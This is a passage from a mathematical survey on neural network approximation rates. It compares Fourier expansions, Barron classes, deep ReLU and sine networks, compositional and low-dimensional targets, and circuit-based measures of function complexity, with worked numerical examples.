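The function sin(2π · 100x) is one of the waves, so the expansion represents it exactly with a single term. Its slope reaches 200π, or about 628, so where the function is steepest, a constant piece with an error of 0.01 can be only 0.02/628 long. Placing the pieces freely would not help much, because the rises and falls of the function add up to 400, and by Kahane's theorem this takes 20,000 pieces. Dividing the function by 628 puts it into the Lipschitz ball and reduces the error to 1.6 × 10^(-5). For a grid of constants, the scaled function is as hard to approximate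 as the worst function in the ball.

The advantage depends on the exact frequency. The function sin(2π · 100.5x) is zero at both ends of the interval, but it is increasing at x = 0 and decreasing at x = 1, so its periodic repetition has a kink. Its two largest coefficients, at frequencies 100 and 101, are both about 0.64 in size, and its coefficients at high frequencies k shrink only like 1/k². At x = 0 all the dropped terms have the same sign, so their sizes add up, and the partial sum needs about 6,400 frequencies to bring the error down to 0.01.

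The function |x − ½| has a kink in the middle and another at the ends. Its expansion is

¼ + (2/π²) · [cos(2πx) + cos(6πx)/9 + cos(10πx)/25 + …].

After J waves, the error is about 1/(2π²J). Six waves are enough for an error of 0.01, but an error of 10^(-6) takes about 51,000. Each wave extends over the whole interval, so the expansion cannot add detail only near the kink, as an adaptive grid can. Two ReLU units represent the function |x − ½| exactly, as max(x − ½, 0) + max(½ − x, 0).

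The Fourier expansion fails on x, the simplest of the four functions, because repeating x end to end produces a jump from 1 to 0. Every sum of waves has the same value at both ends of the interval, but x is 0 at one end and 1 at the other, so the error is at least ½ at one of them however many terms we use. The root-mean-square error does fall, but slowly, and reaching 0.01 takes about 507 frequencies, compared with 29 constant pieces.

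The change of variable x = (1 + cos θ)/2 removes this problem. As x runs from 1 to 0, θ runs from 0 to π. As a function of θ, the target is periodic and at least as smooth as before. For example, the target f(x) = x becomes ½ + ½ cos θ, which has a single wave. Sums of the waves cos(kθ) are polynomials in x, which is how polynomials reach the classical rate on the whole Hölder ball without requiring the targets to be periodic. The function |x − ½| still has a kink when written in terms of θ.

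### Analytic functions

On very smooth functions, the expansion beats every fixed power of W. If f is periodic and analytic, its coefficients shrink geometrically with the frequency. For example,

1/(2 − cos(2πx)) = (1/√3) · [1 + 2q cos(2πx) + 2q² cos(4πx) + …], with q = 2 − √3 ≈ 0.27.

A Fourier expansion with ten frequencies and a constant term has an error below 10^(-6), while a piecewise constant approximation on a grid needs about 1.3 million pieces for the same accuracy. In general, the error of a Fourier expansion with W terms is of order exp(−cW), where c is positive and depends on the function.

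This is somewhat better than the exp(−β√W) error of deep ReLU networks. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (Elbrächter, Perekrestenko and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the network result with explicit sizes. It considers functions on [−1,1] whose derivative of order m is at most m! for every m. Networks with at most nine units per layer, weights of at most 1 and depth of order (log 1/ε)² can approximate any of these functions with error ε. They need this depth because they imitate a polynomial of degree about log(1/ε), and each multiplication takes about log(1/ε) layers.

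In d variables, a Fourier expansion with W terms includes frequencies only up to about W^(1/d), so its error for analytic functions is of order exp(−cW^(1/d)). This error falls much faster with W than the error for Hölder functions, but the decrease still becomes slower as d grows.

### Barron classes

In 1993 Andrew Barron described a class of functions for which the rate hardly depends on d. It starts from the Fourier integral, which allows waves in every direction and of every frequency, including fractions:

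f(x) = ∫ |f̂(ξ)| · cos(2π ξ·x + φ(ξ)) dξ.

The vector ξ has d components and sets the direction and frequency of a wave, ξ·x stands for ξ_1x_1 + … + ξ_dx_d, |f̂(ξ)| is the size of the wave, and φ(ξ) is its shift. Let M be the total size of all the waves, ∫ |f̂(ξ)| dξ. If M is finite, a few waves suffice. Draw N frequencies at random, each with a probability proportional to |f̂(ξ)|, and add up the corresponding waves, each with height M/N. At every input x, the expected value of this sum is f(x) and its variance is at most M²/N. At least one draw therefore has a root-mean-square error of at most

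M/√N.

For M = 1 and an error of 0.01, that is 10,000 waves in any dimension. In ten variables, each wave needs ten frequencies and a shift, so the total is 110,000 numbers.

Barron's theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which resemble step functions. Building a wave from steps takes a total weight proportional to the wave's frequency, so Barron required ∫ |ξ| · |f̂(ξ)| dξ to be finite. *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers* (2020) recounts that under this condition N units reach a root-mean-square error of order N^(-1/2), and that later work extended the theorem to the uniform error.

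Siegel and Xu (2020), in *High-Order Approximation Rates for Shallow Neural Networks*, study smoother versions of the class. The Barron class of smoothness s contains the functions on the cube that have an extension to the whole space with

∫ (1 + |ξ|)^s · |f̂(ξ)| dξ ≤ 1.

For one layer of N cosine units with free frequencies, they prove a root-mean-square error of order

N^(-1/2 − s/d).

The key step is to represent f on the cube using only waves from an evenly spaced lattice of frequencies. About R^d lattice frequencies are smaller than R, so half of the network's units are enough to keep all the waves up to a frequency of order N^(1/d). The definition of the class limits the total size of the remaining waves to about N^(-s/d). Drawing the other half of the units at random from these waves gives an error of about N^(-s/d) · N^(-1/2).

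The choice of frequencies has to depend on the target. There are 2W different waves with whole-number frequencies of size at most about (2W)^(1/d). These waves are orthogonal, so any W basis functions capture, on average, at most half of each wave's mean square. For at least one wave, the error therefore has at least half of the wave's mean square. Scaled to fit into the Barron class, that wave has a height of about W^(-s/d), so the linear method's error is also about W^(-s/d). For s = 1 and d = 10, ignoring constants, a linear method needs 10^20 terms for an error of 0.01, while a sum of waves with free frequencies needs about 2,200.

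### Fast rates on smaller classes

The exponent ½ + s/d is consistent with the classical lower bounds because the Barron class, which Siegel and Xu call "very small", is much smaller than the Hölder ball of the same s. Up to a constant factor, the Barron class contains every function with slightly more than d/2 + s derivatives in the Sobolev sense. A Sobolev ball of smoothness d/2 + s has the classical rate W^(-(d/2+s)/d), which equals W^(-1/2 − s/d). The metric entropies of the Barron class and this Sobolev ball also agree up to a logarithm, according to estimates that Mao and Xu collect.

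| Dimension d | Exponent for Lipschitz functions | Exponent for the Barron class, s = 1 | Smoothness of a Sobolev ball with the same exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 51 |

A rate that hardly depends on d thus belongs to a class whose typical smoothness grows with d. Mao and Xu conclude that such rates are a property of the target class and that the network architecture has no intrinsic advantage. The entropy argument supports the claim about the target class, but the claim about architecture needs a qualification, because a method with fixed basis functions gets only W^(-s/d) on the same class. The Barron class is as small as a class of very smooth functions, but it contains functions that are rough along one direction, such as a function of x_1 alone with little more than one derivative. A method must adapt its waves to that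 direction to benefit from the class's small size.

As in the regression bound for products, the constants can grow exponentially with the dimension d. If f is a product of 20 functions of one variable with M = 2 each, then M for f is 2^20, about a million, and the bound M/√N guarantees an error of 0.01 only with about 10^16 waves. The constant in Siegel and Xu's lattice representation also grows exponentially with d.

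Siegel and Xu show that the rate for ReLU units improves with s only up to a limit. With one layer of N units, the error reaches N^(-2) · log N once s exceeds 1.5(d + 1) + 0.5, which is 17 for d = 10 and 152 for d = 100. Piecewise linear approximation in one dimension also has exponent 2. For cosine units, the rate keeps improving as s increases.

### Networks with periodic activation functions

A network with free frequencies represents sin(2π · 100.5x) with a single sine unit. One such unit with one weight can also produce every pattern of signs at the inputs ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, because the sign of sin(2πθ · 2^j) depends on one binary digit of θ. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, so the argument that limits ReLU networks to the doubled rate does not apply.

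Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk use this property in what they call the deep Fourier expansion. Their networks contain ReLU units and units with a periodic activation function, such as the sine. With W weights, the worst-case error on the Hölder ball is at most

exp(−c√W),

where c depends only on s and d. This is faster than every power of W, and only one of the W weights depends on the target.

That weight stores all the information about the target in its digits, and the speed comes from how the network finds the right digit. To read the sixth digit of a binary code, the network moves the code five places to the left, which means multiplying by 32. Since 5 = 4 + 1, it multiplies by 16, skips the multiplication by 4, and multiplies by 2. In the result z, the sixth digit is the first one after the point. The digits before the point only add full periods to the sine, so the sign of sin(2πz) gives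 the sixth digit, provided the code keeps z away from the points where the sine is zero. A code with a million digits takes 20 such steps. A ReLU network cannot discard the digits before the point all at once, so it has to remove them one by one.

The output needs about log(1/ε) digits, and each takes about log(1/ε) steps, so W is of order (log 1/ε)², which gives the formula for the error. But the single weight needs about ε^(-d/s) · log(1/ε) digits, in line with the metric entropy, and the sine has to be accurate to that many digits. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk call the result "purely theoretical" and do not expect practical technology to be able to implement it.

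Later constructions in this family have explicit sizes. *Layer-wise Geometric Approximation Rates for Deep Networks* (2026) cites a network of sine and ReLU units with L + 2 hidden layers of d(4N − 1) units each. For Lipschitz targets, its average error is at most 2√d · N^(-L). With d = 10, N = 10 and L = 4, this is 0.0006 for six layers of 390 units, or about 770,000 weights. The same paper constructs networks in which every layer already provides an approximation. After ℓ + 4 hidden layers the error is at most (2d + 1) · N^(-ℓ), so each additional layer divides the bound by N. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026) uses a network of the same size for every accuracy, with depth r + 9 for targets whose derivatives up to order r are continuous. The parameters must grow as the error shrinks, though more slowly for smoother targets. As in the earlier constructions,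 the weights must be specified to very many digits.

### How ReLU networks imitate waves

Networks do not need a periodic activation function to benefit from Fourier expansions, because deep ReLU networks can imitate a wave cheaply. Elbrächter and colleagues use the sawtooth functions g_r that also produce squares. A cosine has the same value at a point and at its mirror image, so

cos(π · 2^r · x) = cos(π · g_r(x)) for x between 0 and 1.

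The sawtooth folds the long interval, on which the cosine oscillates many times, onto the interval from 0 to 1. The network then needs only half an oscillation of the cosine, which it approximates using its construction for analytic functions. For example, at x = 0.303 the angle in cos(200πx) is 60.6π. Eight compositions of the tent function, applied to x · 200/256, fold 60.6 to 0.6, which gives the correct value because cos(0.6π) = cos(60.6π) ≈ −0.309.

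For the wave cos(ax) on the interval from −D to D, the resulting network has at most nine units per layer, weights of at most 1 and a depth of order

(log 1/ε)² + log(aD).

Doubling the frequency adds only a fixed number of layers. At frequency 100 in the table, the sawtooth takes 8 compositions, while a single ReLU layer needs about 2,200 units to follow all the oscillations.

If a sum of N waves approximates a target, a deep ReLU network can compute the waves in parallel and add them up. Each wave needs a number of weights that grows like a power of log N, provided the frequencies are no larger than a power of N. Deep ReLU networks therefore match Fourier rates up to logarithmic factors, including the exponent ½ + s/d on the Barron class.

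The same trick works for functions that are rough everywhere but have few waves. One example is

f(x) = cos(2πx) + ¼ cos(2π · 16x) + (1/16) cos(2π · 256x) + …,

where each wave has a quarter of the height and 16 times the frequency of the one before. By Bernstein's theorem it has smoothness ½ and no more. Ignoring constants, a grid needs a million cells for an error of 0.001, and a list of all coefficients in order of frequency is equally long. But six waves are enough, and a ReLU network can imitate them with 21 tent compositions for the fastest one. Elbrächter and colleagues prove that for functions of this type, which Karl Weierstrass introduced as examples of continuous functions without a derivative anywhere, the error falls exponentially with the size of the network.

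Deep ReLU networks are also provably optimal, in the number of weights and the bits needed to store them, on the classes for which wavelets or Gabor systems, which consist of short bursts of waves, are optimal. An engineer who uses a deep ReLU network therefore doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of expansion in advance, though the result only guarantees that good weights exist.

### Fourier features in trained networks

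Since 2023, researchers have found waves inside networks that nobody designed to contain them. The clearest case is modular addition, where the network receives two whole numbers a and b and must return the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. For example, on a clock, where p = 12, nine plus five is two. A network can solve the task by placing each number on a circle and adding b by rotating through b's angle.

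*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies two-layer fully connected networks on this task. Each unit has one list of weights for the possible values of a, another for b and a third for the answer. A discrete Fourier transform splits each list into waves, and in trained networks every unit keeps a single frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same result for networks trained on all input pairs of a generalized form of the task. The other Fourier coefficients of each unit gradually disappear during training.

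Language models show related patterns, but these depend on how the task is presented. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that whether Fourier features emerge depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. If a number takes several tokens, the model has to compute each output token as a sum modulo 1,000, and circular representations form. If the whole number is one token, other strategies also work, and whether Fourier features appear depends on the optimizer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found Fourier features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 in how Meta's language model Llama processes ordinary addition. Changing these features also steered the model's answers to questions about cyclic concepts, which is strong evidence that the model uses them.

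These tasks have periodic answers, so a few waves represent them exactly. The findings do not imply that waves are a good choice for general smooth targets, and experimental results on images are mixed. Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Grids Often Outperform Implicit Neural Representations at Compressing Dense Signals*, compared eight ways of storing images and volumes of about a million values, using 10,000 to 3 million parameters. Several were networks built on waves, including the Fourier feature network, which computes waves with 1,000 randomly drawn frequencies and passes them to ReLU layers.

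On random noise without high frequencies, no method, including those that use waves, reliably beat a plain grid with interpolation at any size. An image with all frequencies up to n in both directions has about (2n + 1)² Fourier coefficients, and its values at the same number of grid points determine it completely. A wave representation therefore saves parameters only if most coefficients are close to zero, and in this noise they were not. On shapes with sharp edges, some of the networks beat the grid at medium sizes.

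*Fourier Neural Networks* (Zhumekenov, Uteuliyeva and colleagues, 2019) found no clear advantage for periodic activation functions on practical tasks. Three Fourier networks and an ordinary sigmoid network all classified about 96 to 97 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, with no significant difference. The paper also reports that trained networks greatly outperform a truncated Fourier series on the function of 100 variables that is 1 inside a ball of radius 1 and 0 outside. This is weak evidence that networks do better, because the samples came from a ball of radius 2, and a point drawn uniformly from that ball lies in the smaller one with probability 2^(-100). The target was therefore 0 at practically every sample, and the networks only had to learn a constant.

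The rates alone do not settle which representation is best for a given signal, so an estimate of the error at a finite size is useful. Nguyen and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Bounding Global and Local Compression Error of Signal Parameterizations*, derive a bound on this error from two approximations of neighbouring sizes. Suppose each added parameter reduces the smallest possible error by no more than the one before, and the error reaches zero at W* parameters. With W parameters, W* − W reductions remain, and none is larger than the first. That first reduction is at most the difference between the best approximations with W and W + 1 parameters, so the error is at most W* − W times that difference. We can compute the difference without knowing the true signal. For Fourier feature networks, the paper proves a weaker version of the bound under additional assumptions. In its experiments, the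 bounds were too large by orders of magnitude, but after rescaling by a constant for each method, the estimates followed the actual errors closely.

### The effect on the benchmark argument

Fourier expansions weaken the first premise of the argument for the benchmark, that the Hölder ball is a reasonable model for targets from many applications because it assumes so little. If a target is a sum of a few waves, the worst-case rate can overstate the number of parameters needed by a factor of tens of thousands, because the ball doesn't account for that structure. Using the structure requires knowing or finding the frequencies, though, and changing a frequency from 100 to 100.5 was enough to raise the number of terms from one to 6,400. Someone who knows only that the target is smooth therefore has no reason to prefer waves to a grid.

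The second premise, the lower bound of order W^(-s/d), still holds. It applies to an ordinary Fourier expansion, which is a weighted sum of fixed functions. The deep Fourier expansion achieves an error below the bound by using weights that are not short and do not depend continuously on the target function. The Barron rates apply to a smaller class of functions, which has its own lower bound. Deep ReLU networks achieve the same rates as Fourier expansions up to logarithmic factors, so those rates are no reason to replace ReLU networks with networks of sines.

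## Are the functions met in practice as hard as the worst case?

Grohs, Klotz and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Phase Transitions in Rate Distortion Theory and Deep Learning*, point out that a worst-case lower bound, such as those for the Hölder ball, only guarantees that at least one hard function exists. If hard functions are rare, an engineer may never meet one, and the worst-case rate is a poor guide to how many parameters a network needs in practice.

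### A random function is almost always hard

Random functions give a rough idea of how common hard functions are. A Lipschitz function of one variable can have a bump of height 1/98 in each of 49 equal cells. If a coin toss decides whether each bump points up or down, there are 2^49 equally likely functions. A method that stores 39 bits has at most 2^39 outputs, and no output is within 0.01 of more than one of these functions. The method's chance of reaching an error of 0.01 is therefore at most 2^(39 − 49), or about one in a thousand. With 29 bits the chance is at most one in a million.

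These functions are hard at only one accuracy, because 49 bits describe each of them exactly. Grohs and colleagues construct functions that are hard at every accuracy by adding random detail at every scale. At scale m there are about 2^(dm) wavelets, each about 2^(-m) wide. If the class limits the maximum of the derivatives, they draw each wavelet's height independently and uniformly from the range that smoothness s allows at that scale, which is −2^(-sm) to 2^(-sm), up to a constant. If the class limits an average of the derivatives, they draw the whole list of heights for each scale at random from the permitted lists.

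A function drawn in this way is unlikely to be close to any function chosen in advance. For every r above s/d and every small ε, the probability that it lies within ε of a given function is at most

2^(−c · ε^(-1/r)),

where c does not depend on ε. A method with R bits has at most 2^R outputs, so it reaches the error ε with a probability of at most 2^(R − c · ε^(-1/r)). Whatever the method, the functions on which its error falls like R^(-r), for some r above s/d, have a total probability of zero. Every rate below s/d, on the other hand, is possible for the whole class with a single method. Grohs and colleagues call this sharp change a phase transition. They prove it for the root-mean-square error on Sobolev and Besov balls, which include the Hölder balls of non-integer smoothness.

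The result also applies to neural networks with W nonzero weights if each weight has at most on the order of log² W digits. Such a network takes about W log² W bits to describe, so with high probability it needs at least about ε^(-d/s) weights to approximate a random function to within ε, even if training finds the best possible weights. The very deep networks with the doubled rate need fewer weights only because their weights have many more digits.

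### Why real targets need not look like these random functions

"Almost every function" is only meaningful relative to a probability measure, and an infinite-dimensional ball has no uniform distribution to use as the default. The same construction with smoothness s + 1, scaled down to fit into the ball of smoothness s, gives another measure on that ball, under which almost every function has the rate (s + 1)/d. The theorem therefore shows that almost every function in the ball is hard under one reasonable measure, but it does not show that target functions in applications follow that measure.

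The measure also gives probability zero to the set of all functions that a person could specify completely. Grohs and colleagues prove that each single function has probability zero, so every countable set of functions does too. A computer program is a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many programs, and the set of functions they can compute has probability zero.

This means that the theorem gives no information about computable functions, which may still be hard to approximate because a program can be long. In a random function, the detail in each cell is unrelated to the detail elsewhere, while a formula or a physical law relates the values in different places. Several kinds of such structure lead to faster rates.

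### Functions built from pieces with few inputs

Suppose the target is a composition of several layers of functions, and each function in a layer depends on only a few outputs of the layer before. Schmidt-Hieber determined the regression rate for this class. Every piece has a number of inputs t and a smoothness s. Its effective smoothness s* is s multiplied by min(s′, 1) for the smoothness s′ of every later layer. Each piece then has its own rate,

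n^(-2s*/(2s*+t)),

and the slowest piece sets the rate for the whole target.

As an example, take a target of 20 variables,

f(x) = h(g_1(x_1, x_2) + g_2(x_3, x_4) + … + g_10(x_19, x_20)),

where h and all the g_i have smoothness 2. The pieces g_i have two inputs and effective smoothness 2, so their rate is n^(-4/6) = n^(-2/3). The function h has one input and the faster rate n^(-4/5). The sum has ten inputs but is infinitely smooth, so it does not slow anything down. The rate for f is therefore n^(-2/3), and halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data. A method that uses only the fact that f has smoothness 2 in 20 variables has the rate n^(-1/6) and needs 64 times as much.

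Effective smoothness matters when a later layer is rough. If h has smoothness ½, as the square root does near zero, an error of δ in the sum can become an error of √δ in the output. The effective smoothness of the g_i falls from 2 to 1, and the rate becomes n^(-1/2).

Schmidt-Hieber proves that sparse ReLU networks reach the rate up to a factor of (log n)³, provided their training error is close to the minimum. Fitting the network does not require knowing which variables belong together. No estimator has a better rate on the class, as long as no piece has more inputs than there are variables in any earlier layer. The logarithms matter at realistic sample sizes. Ignoring constants, the bound for the structured target, n^(-2/3) · (log n)³, is 0.26 for a million samples, while the rate without structure, n^(-1/6), is 0.1. The bound falls below that rate only above about 24 million samples. Schmidt-Hieber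 suspects that two of the three logarithms come from the method of proof.

Wavelet estimators cannot use this kind of structure. Schmidt-Hieber considers targets of the form

f(x) = h(x_1 + x_2 + … + x_d),

where h has smoothness s up to 1. If h zigzags with a period of about 1/K, then f has fine detail in all K^d cells of the cube, and a wavelet estimator has to find the coefficients in each cell from the few samples that lie there. But cells with the same coordinate sum contain the same part of the zigzag. A network can compute the sum in one unit and then use all the samples together to learn h, a function of one variable. The wavelet estimator's squared error falls no faster than n^(-2s/(2s+d)), even if someone who knows the target chooses which coefficients to keep. For s = 1 and d = 20, halving the error takes at least 2,048 times as much data, compared with 2.8 times for the network,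 up to logarithms.

### How general is compositional structure?

Tomaso Poggio and others have argued that functions are normally composed of pieces with few inputs, because every function that a computer can evaluate efficiently can be written this way. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) relies on this argument to claim that its results apply broadly. The argument is plausible, since a computer breaks every program down into operations on a few numbers. But the fast rates also require the pieces to be smooth, and the logic gates of a digital computer work on the digits of x, which jump as x changes.

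Errors can also grow from layer to layer. Nagler and Langer (2026) bound this growth in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*. If each piece can magnify differences in its inputs by a factor C, an error in the first of ℓ layers can grow by a factor of C^(ℓ−1) before it reaches the output. With 20 layers, C = 2 and an error of δ in every piece, the total error can reach about a million times δ. If the pieces have two inputs and smoothness 2, offsetting this growth at the classical rate takes about a million times as many parameters per piece. The number of layers affects the constant in the error rate but not the exponent.

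Huang and colleagues extend the theory to networks with more weights than samples by limiting the size of the weights instead of their number. They measure size by the product of the norms of all the layers' weight matrices. For a function whose pieces form a binary tree over 16 inputs and each have smoothness 2, their bound on the uniform error falls like the norm to the power −1/16. For a general function of smoothness 2 with 16 inputs, the exponent is about −1/52. Halving the bound requires a norm 65,536 times as large for the tree and about 6 × 10^15 times as large for the general function.

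### Inputs that fill only a small part of the cube

An arbitrary smooth function of many variables can be easy to approximate if its inputs stay in a small set. Photographs of one object that moves across the frame and rotates have thousands of pixels, but two coordinates and an angle determine each picture. If each side of the d-dimensional cube is divided into K parts, a set of intrinsic dimension d′ meets about K^(d′) of the K^d grid cells. This is the Minkowski dimension, which need not be a whole number. For example, a straight line through the ten-dimensional cube with K = 50 meets at most 491 of the roughly 10^17 cells.

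Nagler and Langer prove that ReLU networks can exploit this. For targets of smoothness s and inputs in a set of intrinsic dimension d′, networks of width about N and depth about L reach a uniform error on the set of order

(NL)^(-2s/d′),

where the depth includes an additional factor of at most order 1 + √(log L / log N). The number of variables d affects only the constants.

The difficult part of the proof is the lookup. In a full grid, the address of a cell is also its position in the table of coefficients. The 491 relevant cells in the example are scattered among 10^17 addresses, and no simple formula numbers them from 1 to 491. The network turns each address into a single number, stores the digits of the relevant numbers next to their coefficients, and finds the right entry by comparing digits. This requires extra storage of order log(1/ε) per cell. Nagler and Langer show that the extra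 storage is unavoidable if the same class of networks must work for every set of dimension d′, but can be avoided if the set is known in advance.

In regression, the squared error is of order (log n / n)^(2s/(2s+d′)). For s = 2, 20 variables and d′ = 3, halving the squared error takes about 3.4 times as much data, ignoring the logarithm, instead of the 64 times required in dimension 20. The data only need to lie near the set. If noise moves each input by up to δ, the number of cells needed stays about the same as long as the cells are at least 3δ wide. For narrower cells, the number depends on the full dimension.

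Nagler and Langer combine low dimension with composition. A component function may have many inputs if the values that reach it lie in a low-dimensional set. The component with the largest ratio of dimension to smoothness determines the rate.

### Mixed smoothness

The Korobov classes, which bear the name of the mathematician Nikolai Korobov, limit mixed derivatives. For order m = 2, a function in the class has derivatives up to second order in every variable at once, and an average of

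∂^(2d) f / (∂x_1² ∂x_2² … ∂x_d²)

is bounded. The function must also vanish on the border of the cube.

Sparse grids take advantage of this condition on mixed derivatives. They expand the function in products of tents, one for each variable, with widths 2^(-l_1), …, 2^(-l_d). The condition makes the coefficients shrink roughly like 4^(-(l_1 + … + l_d)), so a product of many narrow tents contributes very little. A sparse grid keeps only the products for which l_1 + … + l_d is below a limit. In ten variables, with a finest spacing of 1/64, it keeps 77,505 products, while the full grid has about 10^18.

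Li and Zhang (2025), in *Some Super-Approximation Rates of ReLU Neural Networks for Korobov Functions*, combine sparse grids with bit extraction. For m ≥ 2 and an average error, ReLU networks of width N and depth L reach an error of order

(NL)^(-2m)

up to logarithms, and no power of NL above 2m is possible. The dimension does not appear in the exponent, but it does appear in the powers of the logarithms, which are 2(m + 2)(d + 1) for both log(8N) and log(8L). For m = 2 and d = 10, that power is 88. Even without the constant, the bound does not fall below 1 until width and depth both reach about 10^45. It is an upper bound, and real errors may be far smaller, but for ten variables it guarantees nothing about any network that anyone could build.

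The Korobov class is also small. The exponent 2m is the doubled rate of a Sobolev ball with smoothness md, and Li and Zhang note that the Korobov class contains such functions if they vanish on the boundary, as well as others. As with the Barron classes, the rate does not depend on d, but the class requires more smoothness as d grows. Membership also depends on the choice of coordinates. For a target h(x_1 + … + x_20), the mixed derivative above is the 40th derivative of h, so a function that is easy to approximate as a composition can be far outside the Korobov class.

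### Functions that a short program computes

In all of these classes, difficulty depends on the smoothness of the target or of its pieces. In their June 2026 paper, Kratsios and colleagues instead measure difficulty by the size of a circuit that computes the target, where a circuit is a fixed sequence of elementary operations such as additions, multiplications, maxima and roots. If a circuit computes a function to accuracy ε, a network can compute it to accuracy 2ε by using a small subnetwork for each operation. Their theorem bounds the network's depth, width and number of nonzero weights by those of the circuit, with additional factors that can be large for deep circuits.

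As their main illustration, Kratsios and colleagues compare √x with a typical path of Brownian motion, the random jitter of a particle in a fluid. Both have Hölder smoothness of about ½, and the classical theory gives both a network size of order ε^(-2), or 10,000 for an error of 0.01, ignoring constants. For √x, they give a size of only 1/ε, which is 100.

A short algorithm shows why √x is so easy to approximate. It multiplies x by 4 until the result is at least ¼, takes the square root, and halves that root as many times as it multiplied. For x = 0.0009, five multiplications give 0.9216, whose root is 0.96, and five halvings give 0.03. The square root is very smooth between ¼ and 1, so a short polynomial approximates it well there. If an error of 0.01 is allowed, the algorithm can return 0 for inputs below 0.0001, so it never needs more than six multiplications. Halving the allowed error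 takes only one more multiplication.

The Brownian path has no such shortcut. In a time interval of length 0.0001 it typically moves by about 0.01, independently of its movements in all other intervals, so a method has to record on the order of 10,000 unrelated movements to follow it to within 0.01. The path resembles the random functions of Grohs and colleagues, for which the worst-case rate is also the typical one.

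### Shortest paths

The gap is much wider in high dimensions. Consider a road network of k towns with a road between every two of them. The inputs are the k(k − 1)/2 road lengths, and the target is the shortest distance from town 1 to town 2. For three towns it is

min(W_12, W_13 + W_23),

where W_12 is the length of the road between towns 1 and 2. A ReLU network computes this exactly with two units, since min(a, b) = a − max(a − b, 0) and a is positive. A grid of constants needs a million cells for an error of 0.01 if the lengths are between 0 and 1.

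For more towns, the Bellman–Ford–Moore algorithm starts with the direct road from town 1 to every other town. It then repeatedly checks whether a detour through another town shortens any distance. For ten towns, this takes 1,152 additions and minima. Treated only as a Lipschitz function, the same target has 45 variables, one for each road. The table compares the sizes, leaving out constants.

| Representation for ten towns | Error 0.01 | Error 0.0001 |
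|---|---|---|
| Grid, classical rate | 10^90 | 10^180 |
| Very deep ReLU network, doubled rate | 10^45 | 10^90 |
| Network that imitates the algorithm | 3.6 × 10^5 | 7.1 × 10^5 |
| Operations in the algorithm itself | 1,152 | 1,152 |

The third row uses the bound of Kratsios and colleagues, which for a fixed number of towns grows only like log(1/ε), up to a smaller factor. The growth comes from architectures that can only approximate a minimum. A ReLU network computes minima exactly, so a few thousand units give the exact shortest distance. The bounds in the first two rows are correct for the hardest Lipschitz functions of 45 variables, but the shortest distance is easier to approximate.

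Counting operations can also show that a target is hard. The length of the shortest round trip through all the towns is a Lipschitz function of the same road lengths, so a smoothness class does not distinguish it from the shortest distance between two towns. The standard algorithm for the round trip takes on the order of k² · 2^k operations for k towns. For 20 towns that is about 400 million operations, compared with about 12,000 for the shortest distance.

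The theorem of Kratsios and colleagues starts from a given circuit. A circuit for shortest paths is known, but it already computes the answer without a neural network. For tasks such as recognizing a dog in a photograph, nobody has written down a small circuit, and one is only conjectured to exist.

### Is the structure really there?

Most of these results assume the structure that makes the target easy. Schmidt-Hieber calls it "conceivable" that many problems on which networks do well have a hidden hierarchy of pieces with few inputs, but does not test this on data. Testing it is difficult even in principle, because the same function can be decomposed in more than one way. For example, the product xy can be treated as a single function of two inputs or written as a difference of two squares.

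*Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) studies targets made of such pieces and notes that several graphs of pieces can represent the same function, so even unlimited input–output data may not reveal the right one. The paper therefore uses the graph only as a reference for comparison and does not require the learner to recover it.

Low intrinsic dimension is easier to measure, since it can be estimated from the distances between neighbouring data points. Nagler and Langer cite two studies that do this. Alessio Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that the activity in the hidden layers of trained networks typically lies near low-dimensional sets, and Lucrezia Valeriani and colleagues reported similar results for large transformers in 2023. These measurements support the assumption that later pieces receive low-dimensional inputs. But they were made on trained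 networks, so the low dimension may be partly due to training. They also do not show how smooth the target is on these sets.

Even when the intrinsic dimension is low, the rate may still be slow. With s = 2 and an intrinsic dimension of 30, the rate is n^(-2/17), and halving the squared error takes about 360 times as much data. For images with thousands of pixels, this would be much faster than the rate without low-dimensional structure, but it is slower than the rate for an equally smooth, unstructured target of 20 variables.

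Fast learning does not prove that a target has structure either. A target of 20 variables with smoothness 20 and no other structure has the rate n^(-40/60) = n^(-2/3), the same as a composition of two-variable pieces with smoothness 2, so a curve of error against sample size cannot distinguish them. Some special cases allow a direct check. If the target is a sum of functions of one variable each, the effect of changing x_1 does not depend on x_2, and anyone who can evaluate the target can test this with four values. A general composition has no such simple test, because its outer functions can mix all the inputs.

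## Do trained networks reach the rates that are proved for constructed ones?

An approximation theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but training has to find them from a finite set of samples. *Precision Machine Learning* (Michaud, Liu and Tegmark, 2022) separates the sources of error in a trained network. The architecture error is what remains with the best possible weights. The generalization gap comes from training on finitely many samples, and the optimization error comes from ending at weights that do not fit those samples as well as possible. Approximation rates bound only the architecture error.

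For some constructions, the other two parts add little error. In Yarotsky's ReLU network, only the output layer depends on the target, so we can set all the other weights by hand and train that layer alone. The training error is then a quadratic function of the trained weights, so every local minimum is a global one, and with enough well-spread samples the trained network reaches the classical rate. In practice, training usually adjusts all the weights.

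### Why gradient descent should miss the doubled rate

Very deep ReLU networks reach the doubled rate through bit extraction, which is impossible if the weights depend continuously on the target function. With a smooth activation function, gradient descent produces weights that do depend continuously on the target, if the starting weights, the order of the samples and the number of steps are fixed. This is because each step changes the weights by a multiple of the gradient of the training error, which depends continuously on the current weights and on the target's values at the samples. By the Borsuk–Ulam argument, the Hölder ball therefore contains a function on which the trained network has a uniform error of at least a constant times W^(-s/d), however many steps the training takes.

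For ReLU networks this is only a strong hint, because their gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off at a sample, and a rule that stops training at a certain error is also discontinuous. The hard function may also change with the random initialization.

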